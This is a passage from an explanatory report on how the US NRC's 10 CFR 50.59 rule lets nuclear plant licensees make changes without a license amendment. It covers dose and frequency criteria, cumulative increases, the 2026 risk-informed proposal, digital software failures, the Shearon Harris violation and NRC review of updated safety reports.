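As an example of a minimal increase, the NRC described replacing a valve driven by an electric motor with one driven by compressed air. The change qualifies provided that the new valve meets the quality requirements, has the backup power source the design calls for, and can fail only in ways the existing analysis covers. But if a licensee replaces two valves that back each other up, and both new valves take their air from one compressor, they are no longer independent, so the licensee needs an amendment.

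A licensee can even replace an automatic action with a manual one without prior approval if the change passes an evaluation. The action must be in the plant's procedures and training, and the licensee must have shown that operators can finish it in time under the workload and conditions of a real accident. The evaluation must also consider how operators would recover from a mistake and how the change would affect other plant systems.

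Some licensees do calculate frequencies, and the institute's draft gave them numbers to use:

- An increase in the frequency of an accident is minimal if it is no more than 10 percent, or if the resulting frequency stays below one in a million per year or a threshold specific to the plant.
- An increase in the likelihood of a malfunction is more than minimal if the likelihood more than doubles.

The institute considered both figures consistent with a December 1998 NRC staff report on bringing risk estimates into 50.59. The staff had been unable to find a figure that suited every accident and malfunction. The two figures do not fully solve that problem, because they apply only when a licensee has chosen to calculate.

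The malfunction test allows a doubling and the accident test only a 10 percent rise because the two limits apply at different levels. The factor of two is for a single component, when the change affects only that component. Plants have backups, so one pump that fails twice as often may barely affect how often an accident occurs. A change that doubled the likelihood of the whole emergency power system failing would probably increase the frequency of a station blackout, in which a plant loses all its alternating-current power, by more than 10 percent. It would then fail the accident test even though it passed the malfunction test.

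### Worse consequences

In criteria (iii) and (iv), "consequences" means the radiation dose that an accident would give to the public or to plant workers, chiefly the control room operators. It excludes the doses workers receive in routine operation and maintenance, which other rules control. Licensees already calculate accident doses for the safety analysis report, so the NRC could define "minimal" with numbers for these criteria.

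The NRC had proposed three possible definitions of a minimal increase in 1998. Most commenters preferred the one that allowed an increase of a tenth of the remaining margin to the legal dose limit. Some asked for a fifth, and others wanted no review until the dose reached the limit. The NRC rejected the last idea because a rise all the way to the limit could hardly be called minimal, and because the agency could not confirm the licensee's work before the change was made.

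Under the final rule's guidance, an increase in dose is minimal if it meets two conditions:

1. The increase is no more than 10 percent of the difference between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit.
2. The new dose does not exceed the guideline for that accident in the Standard Review Plan, the handbook that NRC staff use when they review applications.

In 1999, the NRC's regulatory limits on radiation dose were 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid for a person near the plant, and 5 rem to the whole body for control room operators. The Standard Review Plan sets stricter guidelines for some of the more likely accidents. For a steam generator tube rupture, for instance, the guideline is generally 30 rem to the thyroid, a tenth of the regulatory limit.

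The NRC worked through four cases, which the institute adopted in its draft. All figures are in rem:

| Accident | Dose before | Dose after | Increase | A tenth of the margin | Ceiling | Amendment needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel handling accident | 50 | 70 | 20 | 25 | 75 | No |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 25 | 29 | 4 | 27.5 | 30 | No |
| Fuel handling accident | 25 | 65 | 40 | 27.5 | 75 | Yes |
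| Loss of coolant, dose in control room | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | Yes |

In the two fuel handling cases, a plant whose calculated dose rises from 25 rem to 65 needs approval, but one whose dose rises from 50 to 70 does not, although it ends with the higher dose. This is because the criterion mainly looks at how much a single change raises the dose above the one in the analysis on file. The guideline then caps the resulting dose.

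A few plants were licensed with calculated doses already above the guideline, so the second condition would have ruled out any increase. For these plants, the NRC treated a difference of about 0.1 rem as within the error of the calculation. A plant with a calculated dose of 77 rem, against a guideline of 75, could go to 77.1 without approval but not to 77.2.

### New kinds of accident or malfunction

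Criteria (v) and (vi) do not allow for small effects, because the safety analysis report has no earlier figure to compare with a new kind of event. Licensees instead have to decide whether an event is new.

For accidents, the test is whether the type is different. An accident counts only if it is credible, meaning roughly as likely as those the safety analysis report already covers. A sequence that requires several independent failures at once does not count. A new cause of a familiar accident does not make it a different type, but it may make the accident more frequent and so matter under criterion (i). Commenters suggested asking whether engineers writing the safety analysis report today would have included the accident, and the NRC accepted this approach in substance.

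A change can also make a previously improbable accident likely enough that the licensee must consider it. Engineers have studied the simultaneous rupture of several steam generator tubes in detail, but a plant's design basis may exclude it as too improbable. If a change made such a rupture credible, the licensee could need a license amendment.

For malfunctions, the test is whether the *result* differs from any the safety analysis report already covers. Suppose a licensee installs a pump of a new design that can fail in a way the old one could not. If the failure only stops the pump, and the report covers a stopped pump, the result is not new. Now suppose the licensee adds a normally open vent line to the outlet of an emergency cooling pump. If the line lets empty pockets form in the piping, the system may not work properly even though the pump is running. The licensee needs approval unless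 the existing analysis covers that outcome.

Before 1999, the rule applied to malfunctions of a different *type*, so a new way of breaking down could require approval even when the plant would respond exactly as before. The NRC relaxed the test to cover only malfunctions with a different *result*, but refused when a commenter proposed the same wording for accidents. That wording would have let a licensee introduce a new type of accident without approval if the outcome matched one already analyzed. The NRC considered that inconsistent with another of its regulations, under which a new kind of accident counts as a significant hazard. A malfunction's result is especially hard to judge for software, where one error can disable several backups at once.

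### Limits on the barriers

Three barriers separate a power reactor's radioactive material from the environment: the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the reactor coolant system, and the containment building. Under criterion (vii), a licensee needs approval for a change that would cause the plant to exceed a design limit for one of these barriers, or that would alter the limit.

A limit falls under this criterion if it is a number, appears in the safety analysis report and is fundamental to the barrier's integrity. The containment building's design pressure is one example. The flow from an emergency pump does not qualify, even though the barrier may depend on it, so the licensee has to work out how a weaker pump would affect the temperatures and pressures at the barrier.

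One of the NRC's examples concerns the auxiliary feedwater pumps, which supply water to the steam generators after certain accidents. The plant's safety analysis report lists their flow as 700 gallons a minute, but a test shows that they can now deliver only 500, a loss of more than a quarter. The licensee reruns its safety analyses with the same methods, finds that the limits on the barriers are still met, and decides to leave the pumps as they are. It must write a 50.59 evaluation and correct the report, but it doesn't need a license amendment. The NRC would first learn of the reduced flow from a summary of the evaluation and a revised page of the report.

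Under criterion (vii), a licensee may use up all the remaining room below the limit in one change, but may not exceed the limit by any amount. In the earlier invented example, with a predicted peak pressure of 40 units and a limit of 50, a rise to 43 now passes, and so does a rise to 50. If these figures were doses, the licensee could use only a tenth of the gap between the predicted value and the limit.

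No commenter wanted a graduated approach for barriers. The NRC justified omitting one on the grounds that the limit itself is typically far enough from the point of failure to give confidence in the barrier, and that criterion (viii), which restricts changes to methods of evaluation, keeps a licensee from gaining margin through a less conservative calculation. The same reasoning could apply to doses, since the NRC also described its dose limits as conservative. The agency probably treated doses differently in part because the criteria on consequences contain the word "minimal", which it had to give some meaning, and the criterion on barriers does not.

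### How minimal increases add up

Each evaluation starts from the plant as earlier changes left it, so a licensee can make one minimal increase after another. The rule about a tenth of the margin can be used to calculate exactly how much these increases could add up to.

As an illustration, suppose the calculated dose from some accident is 10 rem, the limit is 25, and no lower guideline applies. The margin is 15 rem, so an increase of 1.5 is minimal. If the licensee uses all of it, the dose becomes 11.5 and the margin 13.5. The next change may then add 1.35. Each change of the maximum size leaves nine tenths of the margin before it, so after *n* changes:

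margin = 15 × 0.9^n, and dose = 25 − 15 × 0.9^n

| Changes so far | Dose (rem) | Margin left (rem) | Largest next increase (rem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 13.5 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 1.22 |
| 7 | 17.8 | 7.2 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 19.8 | 5.2 | 0.52 |
| 22 | 23.5 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

The dose never reaches 25 rem, however many changes the licensee makes, but seven changes use up more than half of the margin and 22 use up about nine tenths. A licensee would need an amendment to go from 10 rem to 17.8 in a single change, because that is about five times the permitted increase, but it could make the same increase in seven changes without one.

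The same thing can happen with the NRC's own figures. In the third case above, an increase from 25 rem to 65 needed approval. If two unrelated changes each added 20 rem, the first would take the dose to 45 and the second to 65. The permitted increases would be 27.5 rem and then 25.5, so the plant could reach 65 rem without approval. The guideline would not prevent this, because it caps the dose at 75 rem.

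In practice this would usually happen slowly. The Inspector General estimated in 2014 that a reactor has only about five evaluations a year. Most of them presumably have nothing to do with the dose from any one accident. Ten maximum increases for the same accident could take decades, but reactors do run that long.

In 1998, the NRC proposed that licensees describe, in each update of the safety analysis report, how every change had affected the probability and consequences of accidents and the relevant margins, so that its staff could track the cumulative effect. Many commenters objected that this was burdensome and unnecessary when each increase was minimal, and that it would force them to quantify increases they had judged only qualitatively. The NRC dropped the requirement, agreeing that the burden was not justified given the specific criteria it had adopted and the updates that licensees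 already had to submit.

That was a reasonable answer for doses, because the permitted increase shrinks as the calculated dose approaches the limit, and the Standard Review Plan often sets a lower ceiling. Each new calculated dose also goes into the safety analysis report, where an inspector can compare it with the original.

The limit on accumulated increases is much weaker for the first two criteria. Each 10 percent increase in frequency is 10 percent of the current frequency, so the permitted step grows instead of shrinking. After eight such increases, an accident is more than twice as frequent as at the start (1.1^8 is about 2.14). A component whose likelihood of failure doubles three times is eight times as likely to fail. Neither figure caps the total increase, though other requirements would probably intervene at some point, since the accident might move into a more frequent class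 or the equipment might no longer meet its code.

Most evaluations don't produce a figure. If engineers conclude that the effect of a change is too small or uncertain to call an increase, they have no earlier increase to add to in the next evaluation. Twenty such effects could together make an accident noticeably more frequent without any single evaluation showing it. The commenters were right that they had no numbers to report, but that lack of numbers is why the combined increase could go unnoticed.

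Some commenters pointed out that the moving baseline can also work against licensees. In the illustration above, a licensee at 10 rem could make a change that raised the dose to 11. If it had first installed better filters that lowered the dose to 8, the permitted increase would be 1.7 rem, and a later change that raised the dose to 11 would require an amendment. The rule therefore gives licensees an odd incentive not to record improvements in their analyses, because doing so limits the changes they can later make without approval.

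### The 2026 proposal to use risk estimates

The NRC's July 2026 proposal would give licensees another way to satisfy the first two criteria. A new paragraph, 50.59(e), would let them use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the plant that estimates how often accidents would happen and how they would unfold. Its two main results are how often an accident would severely damage the fuel (core damage frequency) and how often one would release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby could evacuate (large early release frequency). If a change raised both figures only slightly, the licensee could conclude that the increase in accidents or malfunctions was no more than minimal.

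In 1999, some commenters told the NRC that "minimal" was too vague and asked for numbers. Some suggested taking them from Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC uses to judge changes to a plant's licensing basis by their effect on core damage frequency and large early release frequency. The NRC declined for two reasons. It had written the guide for changes that its staff would review and approve, not for changes that licensees would approve themselves. The guide also covered severe accidents beyond those the plant was designed for, while 50.59 is based on design-basis accidents. The NRC concluded that combining the two approaches would require more fundamental changes to the rule.

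The industry's 2000 draft did let licensees use a risk model as one of several tools, but for the narrower purpose of calculating how often a particular accident would occur. They could then apply the 10 percent figure. Under the new paragraph, they would look at how the change affects the risk of the whole plant.

The NRC attaches several conditions:

- The model must fully cover the proposed change, and the NRC must already have found it acceptable in an earlier application that it approved.
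- The results must show the effect of the change and provide a baseline for judging the plant's overall risk.
- The change must preserve safety margins and defense in depth, the principle that a plant should have several independent layers of protection and not depend too heavily on any one.
- The other six criteria continue to apply as they stand.

Licensees could choose the new route or keep using engineering judgment. The NRC's explanation of the proposal refers to "small changes" in the two frequencies but does not define "small." The NRC's draft guidance on applying the paragraph, DG-1466, would become the fourth revision of Regulatory Guide 1.187.

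The choice of measure can determine whether a change needs a license amendment. Suppose an accident happens once in 100 years and leads to core damage in one of every 100,000 cases (all numbers in this example are invented). A change makes the accident 30 percent more frequent. Under the 10 percent figure, the licensee needs an amendment. But the accident contributes only one in 10 million per year to the core damage frequency, so the change adds three in 100 million per year. If the plant's total is two in 100,000 per year, it rises by 0.15 percent. On the new route, the licensee could probably make the change without an amendment.

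This appeals to the NRC, which argues that a very small increase in calculated risk is unlikely to undermine the basis on which it licensed the plant, and that it and the licensees should spend their time on changes that matter more. Risk models have matured since the current plants were licensed, and they can reveal weaknesses that traditional analysis misses. The agency already uses them in its maintenance and fire protection rules and in its inspection program. It also expects numbers to make licensees' decisions more consistent than judgment alone does.

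A risk model would also help with accumulation. If a licensee keeps its model up to date, the total risk will reflect the combined effect of twenty small changes, which separate qualitative judgments would never show. The NRC does not make this argument in its explanation of the new paragraph, and it mentions no limit there on the total from a series of small increases.

The 1999 objections still have some force. Criterion (i) protects one layer of defense, the prevention of accidents, regardless of how well the plant would cope with them. Core damage frequency combines prevention and coping in a single number, so strong safety systems can offset a rise in accidents. The defense-in-depth condition is meant to limit this trade-off, but it requires judgment, which the licensee would exercise alone under the new paragraph. For a fuller account of the condition, the NRC refers licensees to Regulatory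 Guide 1.174, which it had written for changes that its own staff would review.

If a change has an effect that the model leaves out, the calculated risk will stay the same and the change will look harmless. The NRC's first condition addresses this by requiring the model to cover the change fully. As in screening, the licensee would decide whether it does, and could overlook an effect.

Because the route is optional, it would mostly let licensees approve more changes themselves. A licensee whose change fails the 10 percent test could try the risk model instead. In principle, a licensee could also fall back on engineering judgment if the model's result was unfavorable, but it might have trouble defending that choice to an inspector who had seen the result.

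The new paragraph is a small part of a 553-page proposal, according to Power Magazine. The NRC estimates that the full proposal would save the agency and the industry a net $1.86 billion, before discounting. The proposal was still pending in late October 2026. Licensees must keep using the 1999 test until the NRC issues a final version.

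## Analysis methods and software, where the test is hardest to apply

Under the eight criteria, engineers compare the plant before and after a change. For a pump or a valve, they can usually measure or calculate both conditions. The comparison is harder when a licensee replaces a calculation in its safety analysis report, because engineers use that calculation to make it. It is also harder when a licensee replaces hard-wired equipment with software, because nobody can estimate from past breakdowns how often a program will fail.

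### How a different calculation can hide a weaker plant

Criterion (viii) requires an amendment to depart from a method of evaluation, meaning the calculation or computer model that the safety analysis report uses to show that the plant is safe.

Suppose a containment building has a design limit of 50 units of pressure, and the approved method predicts a peak of 46 after a pipe break. The licensee wants to install weaker cooling fans. It also has a newer computer model, which assumes that more steam condenses on the building's cold walls. The two methods give these peak pressures (all the numbers are invented):

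| | Present fans | Weaker fans |
|---|---|---|
| Approved method | 46 | 52 |
| Newer model | 39 | 45 |

The weaker fans add six units under both methods. But if the licensee compared the 46 in its existing report with the 45 from the newer model, it would conclude that the weaker fans had made the plant safer. According to the NRC's 2026 proposal, NRC staff ruled out such comparisons in 1997. A licensee had to analyze the plant before and after the change with the same valid method, such as one the NRC had already approved.

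Using one method throughout is not enough if the licensee can choose the method, because it could often pick one that gives the result it wants. With the weaker fans, the approved method calculates a pressure over the limit, so the change needs an amendment, but the newer model calculates a pressure below it.

The newer model may well be more accurate. Engineers build pessimistic assumptions into safety analyses to cover what they do not know, and those assumptions may account for the entire seven-unit gap between the methods. But the NRC accepted the plant on the basis of analyses that included them. When the agency wrote criterion (viii) in 1999, it wanted to keep control of such margins, and it allowed licensees "only a small degree of flexibility" where a change of method made results less conservative.

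### What a licensee may change without approval

The rule's definition of a departure covers two situations:

- A licensee that changes an element of its existing method, such as an assumption about heat transfer, needs an amendment unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same".
- A licensee that switches to another method needs an amendment unless the NRC has approved that method for the intended application.

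A revised method gives conservative results if it predicts worse conditions in the plant than the old method did. In the example, a revision that raised the predicted pressure from 46 to 48 would be conservative, even though it leaves less room below the limit, while one that lowered the prediction to 42 would not.

This condition does not apply to a switch, as the NRC explains in its regulatory guide. If the agency had already approved the newer model for predicting containment pressure in plants of this kind, the licensee could adopt it, gain seven units of room and then install the weaker fans without an amendment. The NRC would have examined the model, but not necessarily this plant's use of it. Much therefore depends on whether the licensee correctly judges that its use matches the approved one.

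The industry guide, NEI 96-07, blurred these two situations. In a 2016 draft of the regulatory guide, the NRC reported that its staff had found a misleading sentence in NEI 96-07 while reviewing licensees' screenings and evaluations. The sentence let a licensee use a revised method if the results were essentially the same as those of "the previous revision of the same methodology", which might not be the revision in the plant's safety analysis report. Suppose the report relies on version 1 of a computer code, and versions 2, 3 and 4 each predict a pressure one unit lower than the version before. Version 4 is close to version 3, but it is three units more lenient than version 1.

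The NRC answered that a licensee must compare the revision with the method in its current safety analysis report. In principle, a licensee could still end up just as far from its original method by adopting each version in turn and updating its report every time.

### Approving the process instead of the model

The July 2026 proposal, still pending in late October, would give licensees another way to change methods, based on three kinds of checks. Verification tests whether a computer program solves its equations correctly. Validation compares the program's predictions with experiments or operating data, and uncertainty quantification estimates how far off those predictions could be.

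A new, optional section, 10 CFR 50.221, would let a licensee set up a program for these checks and decide which models it covers. The licensee could then change a method without an amendment if the NRC had approved the program for that method and the new method met the program's criteria for credibility. The NRC defines credibility as the level of trust in a model's ability to make accurate and appropriate predictions for its intended use. The licensee could use only models that had completed the checks, and it would have to match the effort to the risk each model poses.

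The agency would thus review how the licensee decides which models to trust, instead of reviewing each new model. Each evaluation method would need its own process. The agency does not propose to approve one general program for all of them, because reactor designs and the physics involved vary too much.

The NRC's main reason is that a licensee may need an amendment just to use a better tool. The licensee must then pay for the application, and NRC staff must review a change that improves the analysis. Some licensees may keep the old tool to avoid the trouble.

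The agency also expects the proposal to help developers of new reactor designs, who often have little experimental data when they first apply for a license. Some are building test reactors to collect it. Developers could update their methods as the data came in, without a full NRC review each time.

The NRC cites as precedents the US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on assessing the credibility of models and a standard that the aviation industry is developing. The FDA guidance is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it deals with models that manufacturers submit to the agency as evidence for their medical devices. It supports judging a model by how well its maker has tested it, but does not necessarily support letting the maker decide whether that testing is good enough.

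The main objection comes from the NRC's own reasoning in 1999. Under the proposal, the licensee in the example could put the newer model through its program, write the lower pressure into its report, and then install the weaker fans. The NRC wrote the 1999 definitions partly to prevent this sequence, although the analysis would now have been accepted under an approved program. The NRC says such a program would shift attention away from the conservatisms in a particular method.

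Whether that is a good trade depends on the uncertainty estimate. If the newer model's predictions could be off by eight units, a careful uncertainty estimate should include that error, and the licensee could not treat 45 as safely below 50. A stated uncertainty is more informative than pessimism of unknown size, but it can cover only the errors that somebody has thought to look for. The old pessimism also gave some protection against other errors. Uncertainty is harder to estimate for new reactor designs because they have little data, which makes frequent updates useful but validation difficult.

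### One error in every channel

Reactor safety systems have backups, which are useful to the extent that they don't fail at the same time as the equipment they back up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that either of two channels can shut down a reactor and that faulty hardware causes each to fail once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands.

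Now suppose both channels run the same program, and an error in it prevents a response to one demand in 10,000. Both channels fail on that demand, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The chance of losing the shutdown function becomes about a hundred times higher. A third identical channel would hardly help, because it would contain the same error.

A licensee does not have the one-in-10,000 figure for software. Engineers can estimate how often relays fail by counting failures among thousands of relays over many years. Software does not wear out. An error is present from the day of installation and causes a failure when the inputs reach a combination that nobody tested. Thousands of identical units may run for years without trouble and still share an error that appears only in accident conditions.

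Licensees have good reasons to install digital equipment anyway. Their analog parts are obsolete, and replacements are expensive or hard to find. Digital equipment can also check itself continuously and report faults to the operators.

A common-cause software failure can matter for the 50.59 criteria on more frequent accidents, more likely malfunctions, and new types of accident. Criterion (vi), on malfunctions with a different result from those evaluated in the safety analysis report, causes the most difficulty. Safety analyses commonly assume that one piece of equipment fails and its backup works. The loss of every channel at once may be a result that the report does not cover.

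### The violation at Shearon Harris

The industry published its first guideline on digital upgrades in 1993, and the NRC endorsed it two years later. In March 2002 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) sent the agency a new version, NEI 01-01, which took account of the 1999 rule. The NRC endorsed it that November.

NEI 01-01 tells a licensee to analyze how the new equipment and its software could fail, and to judge how dependable they are from the way their makers designed and tested them. For the most important systems, such as the one that shuts down the reactor, the licensee must also assume that the software could fail in every channel and analyze whether the rest of the plant, with its different equipment, could cope.

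NRC's inspection report *Shearon Harris Nuclear Power Plant Unit 1* (2013) shows how a licensee could miss all of this. The North Carolina plant's protection system combines sensor signals to determine when to shut down the reactor and start the emergency equipment. In spring 2012 the licensee replaced the system's circuit boards, whose logic was fixed in the hardware, with boards built around programmable chips. A data file loaded into each chip sets its logic.

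The licensee screened the change out, so it wrote no evaluation. According to the inspectors, it had not recognized that the new boards used software to perform their safety functions. The mistake is understandable, since a chip that a manufacturer configures in advance looks much like any other electronic part. But both redundant halves of the system could contain the same file with the same error.

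After NRC inspectors questioned the screening in 2013, the licensee wrote an evaluation and again concluded that it needed no amendment. It argued that it could rule out a common-cause software failure because Westinghouse, which supplied the boards, had tested their functions thoroughly. It took this argument from a passage in the NRC's Standard Review Plan that exempts a sufficiently testable design from further analysis.

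The inspectors consulted specialists at NRC headquarters and rejected the argument. The passage was for NRC staff reviewing license applications, they decided, and a licensee could not use it to approve its own digital change. They also found gaps in the engineering:

- Westinghouse's analysis of how the boards could fail did not include software failures.
- Commercial vendors had developed the boards with ordinary commercial design practices and tools, which did not meet the quality standards in NEI 01-01.
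- The licensee had not analyzed whether the plant could cope if the software failed throughout the protection system.
- A vendor manual warned of a new software failure that could occur when maintenance workers connected to one type of board, and the inspectors found no sign that the licensee had evaluated the warning.

The NRC concluded that the change had created the possibility of a malfunction with a different result, and that the licensee should have obtained an amendment first. The agency did not show that the boards contained an error. They had passed their tests, and it accepted that the protection system still worked. It rated the safety significance as very low and classed the breach as a Severity Level IV violation, the lowest of its four levels. The licensee began preparing an application for the amendment.

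The licensee had no grounds for ruling out a shared error. Criterion (vi) concerns whether a change creates a *possibility*, so a licensee that has not investigated a possible software failure cannot pass it by pointing out that none has occurred. The case also weakens the assumption that a full evaluation would catch what screening misses, because the same licensee did both and reached the same wrong answer, even though it knew by the time of the evaluation that the NRC was looking.

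Operators of other plants wanted the new boards too. In February 2014, an association of reactor owners asked the NRC to approve a general report on them, which licensees could then cite in their own screenings and evaluations.

### Judging a software failure sufficiently unlikely

Getting approval for a digital safety system could be slow. Duke Energy applied in January 2008 to replace the protection system at its Oconee plant in South Carolina and got approval two years later. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, counted 142 documents submitted to the NRC, 16 supplements to the application and four audits, two of them in Germany. Reuters Events' *US operator urges faster changes to I&C rules holding back digitization* reports that the industry put the review at five years, which presumably includes more than the formal application.

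Licensees therefore had a reason to limit digital upgrades to equipment they could change under 50.59. NEI's *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades* describes two decades of such upgrades to non-safety systems, such as turbine and feedwater controls.

Meanwhile, NRC inspectors found that licensees applied NEI 01-01 inconsistently and documented their reasoning poorly. In October 2016 the agency's commissioners gave directions for modernizing its approach to digital equipment. The staff published draft guidance in July 2017, rewrote much of it after discussions with the public and the industry, and issued the final version in May 2018. That version, NRC's *Clarification on Endorsement of Nuclear Energy Institute Guidance in Designing Digital Upgrades* (2018), is formally a supplement to RIS 2002-22, the notice that had endorsed NEI 01-01.

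The supplement explains how to make a qualitative assessment, a written judgment of how likely a digital change is to fail, including through a common cause. The licensee considers the equipment's design, the quality of the process that produced it, and its record in service together. A strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. A new device with little operating history might still qualify if it is simple and engineers can test it thoroughly and account for any states they have not tested.

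If the assessment shows that the likelihood of a software failure is "sufficiently low", the licensee can leave the effects of that failure out of its 50.59 evaluation. As far as that failure is concerned, the change then passes the criteria on accident frequency, malfunction likelihood, new types of accident and different results. Otherwise, the licensee must work out what would happen if the software failed.

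The likelihood is sufficiently low only if it is much lower than that of the failures the safety analysis report considers, such as the breakdown of a single pump. It must also be comparable to that of common-cause failures the report leaves out, such as design flaws, maintenance errors and calibration errors. The threshold for a credible failure is different, and depends only on whether the failure is about as likely as the malfunctions the report already assumes.

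The definition sets a demanding standard but gives no way to measure whether a device meets it. Nobody has good figures for how often a hidden design flaw disables several backups at once, so the licensee compares one unknown likelihood with another. As a safeguard, the supplement requires the licensee to record its reasoning in enough detail for an independent third party to verify the judgment. This requirement would have exposed the missing analyses at Shearon Harris, but two competent reviewers could still disagree after reading the same record.

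The NRC did not extend this approach to the most important systems. The supplement does not cover replacing the reactor protection system, the system that starts emergency equipment, or the internal logic of either, so a licensee could not rely on it to approve boards like those at Shearon Harris.

### Screening digital changes

While the NRC was writing the supplement, the industry was preparing Appendix D to NEI 96-07, which covers digital changes. NEI's *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020) is the version the NRC endorsed, with clarifications, in the second revision of Regulatory Guide 1.187 in June 2020 and again in the third revision a year later. Licensees may follow either Appendix D or the older advice on 50.59 in NEI 01-01, but they may not combine parts of the two.

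Appendix D states that a change does not need an evaluation merely because it introduces software. But software may make equipment slightly more likely to fail, and in redundant safety systems it may make a common-cause failure slightly more likely. NEI therefore advises that most digital changes to these systems are adverse and need an evaluation. A licensee can still screen out a simple device, such as a digital transmitter that reads one input and sets one output, if the engineering work shows that it introduces no common-cause failure. If the redundant channels run different software, the licensee does not need to consider a shared software error.

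Replacing one digital device with another can also require an evaluation. The new device may respond at a different speed or fail in different ways, even if it does the same job.

The main text of NEI 96-07 required an evaluation for any change to the controls and displays operators use. Appendix D relaxed this rule by letting a licensee screen out some of these changes, such as replacing switches with a touch screen, after studying how operators would use the new controls. The 2021 revision of the regulatory guide limits this. One industry example could have suggested that a slower operator response was harmless if the study found it still "timely and comparable". The NRC replied that a study cannot show this by itself, and that the licensee may screen out a slower response only if it stays within a time given in the safety analysis report.

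### The dispute over a different result

If a licensee cannot show that a common-cause failure is sufficiently unlikely, it has to decide whether the failure would have a different result from any in its safety analysis report. The NRC and the industry disagreed for about two years over what "a different result" means.

Suppose a plant controls the water flowing to its steam generators with four valves, each with its own analog controller. According to the plant's report, if one valve sticks open, the fuel temperature peaks at 40 units, against a limit of 50 (again, the numbers are invented). The licensee replaces these with four digital controllers that run the same program, so an error in the program could now open all four valves at once. The engineers rerun the analysis and get a peak of 47.

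Four open valves are plainly a different event from one open valve, but the analysis still concludes that the fuel stays within its limit. The older guidance told licensees to check whether the report had considered the malfunction at the level of the component or of the whole system, and to compare results at that level. By that test, the failure of all four valves could easily count as different. The industry wanted to compare the final outcome of the safety analysis instead.

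In comments on a July 2018 draft of Appendix D, NRC (2018) objected that this question was not specific to digital equipment. The staff said the industry should make any revision to the meaning of "different result" in the main guidance, not in an appendix for one kind of change. They also complained that the draft based the conclusions in its examples only on the results of malfunctions, when other considerations could matter.

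The next version went further by allowing a result to count as different only if the report already contained a safety analysis to compare it with. If nobody had analyzed the failure of a piece of equipment, that failure could never count as having a different result. The NRC took exception to this in its 2019 draft guide, and the industry removed it in the 2020 version. The NRC was right to object, because there is little reason to exempt a failure from review when nobody has analyzed it.

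The settlement was a test with two parts. A change creates a different result, and needs an amendment, if it does either of these things:

1. It invalidates a basic assumption behind the report's earlier evaluations of malfunctions.
2. It leaves an existing safety analysis no longer bounding, for instance because the revised analysis fails to meet its acceptance criteria.

The four valves pass the second part, since 47 is below 50. They probably pass the first too, if the analysis relies on other equipment to protect the fuel. The answer changes if the same program controls two emergency pumps that back each other up. The report assumes that one pump will work if the other fails, but an error in the shared program could disable both. The licensee would need an amendment even if a new analysis showed that the plant could survive without either pump.

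Appendix D did not define "basic assumption," so the phrase needed explaining. In a May 2020 draft, the NRC took it to mean mainly the conditions under which the method of evaluation was valid. By the 2021 revision, the NRC took it to mean the functions that the analysis assumes equipment will perform, such as shutting down the reactor. Questions about the method itself belong only under criterion (viii).

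The NRC accepted this test, which gives licensees some room under a criterion that appears to allow none. A fuel temperature that rises from 40 to 47 does not count as a different result, because the NRC treats meeting the acceptance criteria as the result of the analysis. This reading is defensible and resembles the criterion on barriers, which also lets a licensee use up the room below a limit. But it means a shared software error can bring a plant much closer to its limit without triggering a review under criterion (vi).

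The acceptance criteria must come from the plant's safety analysis report or from documents in its licensing basis. A licensee may not borrow them from NRC regulations, because the rule requires comparing a change with what the report contains. Some reports contain no criteria, only a statement that the outcome of an accident is acceptable. Unless the supporting documents supply them, the licensee must go back to comparing failures at the component or system level.

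## Reports, inspections and penalties after the change

The NRC checks changes that licensees approve themselves only afterward, and it never checks most of them. It relies mainly on the records that licensees must write and on inspectors who read a small selection of those records.

### Records and reports

For every change it evaluates, the licensee must write down why it concluded that the change needed no license amendment. The rule's text requires it to keep records of facility changes until its license ends, but records of procedure changes, tests and experiments for only five years. A procedure can stay in use much longer, so a licensee may lawfully throw away the reasoning behind steps its operators still follow.

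The size of a change affects the paperwork but not whether the change needs approval. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) notes that, under the industry guide, the reasoning should be more detailed when a change is complex or important to safety. According to the NRC's 2001 inspection guidance, the technical specifications at most plants require an onsite group to review changes affecting safety.

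Licensees send the NRC two documents. One is a summary report, due at least every 24 months, that briefly describes each change and summarizes its evaluation. At five evaluations per reactor per year, a two-year report would cover about ten changes. The other is the updated safety analysis report, due every year or within six months of each refueling outage, with no more than 24 months between updates. The NRC may therefore first read about a change two years after the licensee made it.

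### Who reads the updates

Project managers at NRC headquarters coordinate the agency's work on particular plants. Under an internal handbook, they are supposed to review each updated safety analysis report within 90 days, spend about eight hours on it, and consider the changes the licensee made under 50.59. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014), which also estimated how often licensees use the rule, examined whether project managers did this.

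It examined 21 updates that two headquarters branches received between April 2010 and March 2014. Project managers reviewed five within 90 days of receipt, seven between 90 days and a year, and nine after more than a year. Two of the written reviews mentioned the self-approved changes, three others stated that the reviewer had not looked at them, and 16 did not mention them. For San Onofre, the NRC could document only two reviews of the six updates it received between 2001 and 2011. The two reviews were written eleven years apart, and neither mentioned 50.59.

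A late review is also less thorough. Bars in the margin mark what is new in each update, but one project manager told the inquiry that the bars "roll off" from one update to the next. Someone who reads only the latest version after several years will probably miss some earlier changes.

The project managers were not sure whose job it was to review the 50.59 changes. One thought another headquarters group did it, and another thought regional inspectors used the summaries. Their superiors disagreed about how much the review mattered. A deputy executive director called it critical for knowing whether a plant complies with its licensing basis, while a former director of the reactor office described it as bookkeeping.

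A late review of these updates can be more than a bookkeeping problem. When the NRC decided in 1999 not to make licensees report the cumulative effect of their changes, one of its reasons was that they already submitted the updates. The updates can reveal a slow loss of margin only if somebody compares one with the next. Dapas and colleagues reported that the agency responded to the inquiry by setting up a working group to write clearer instructions for project managers and promising training.

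### Inspecting a sample

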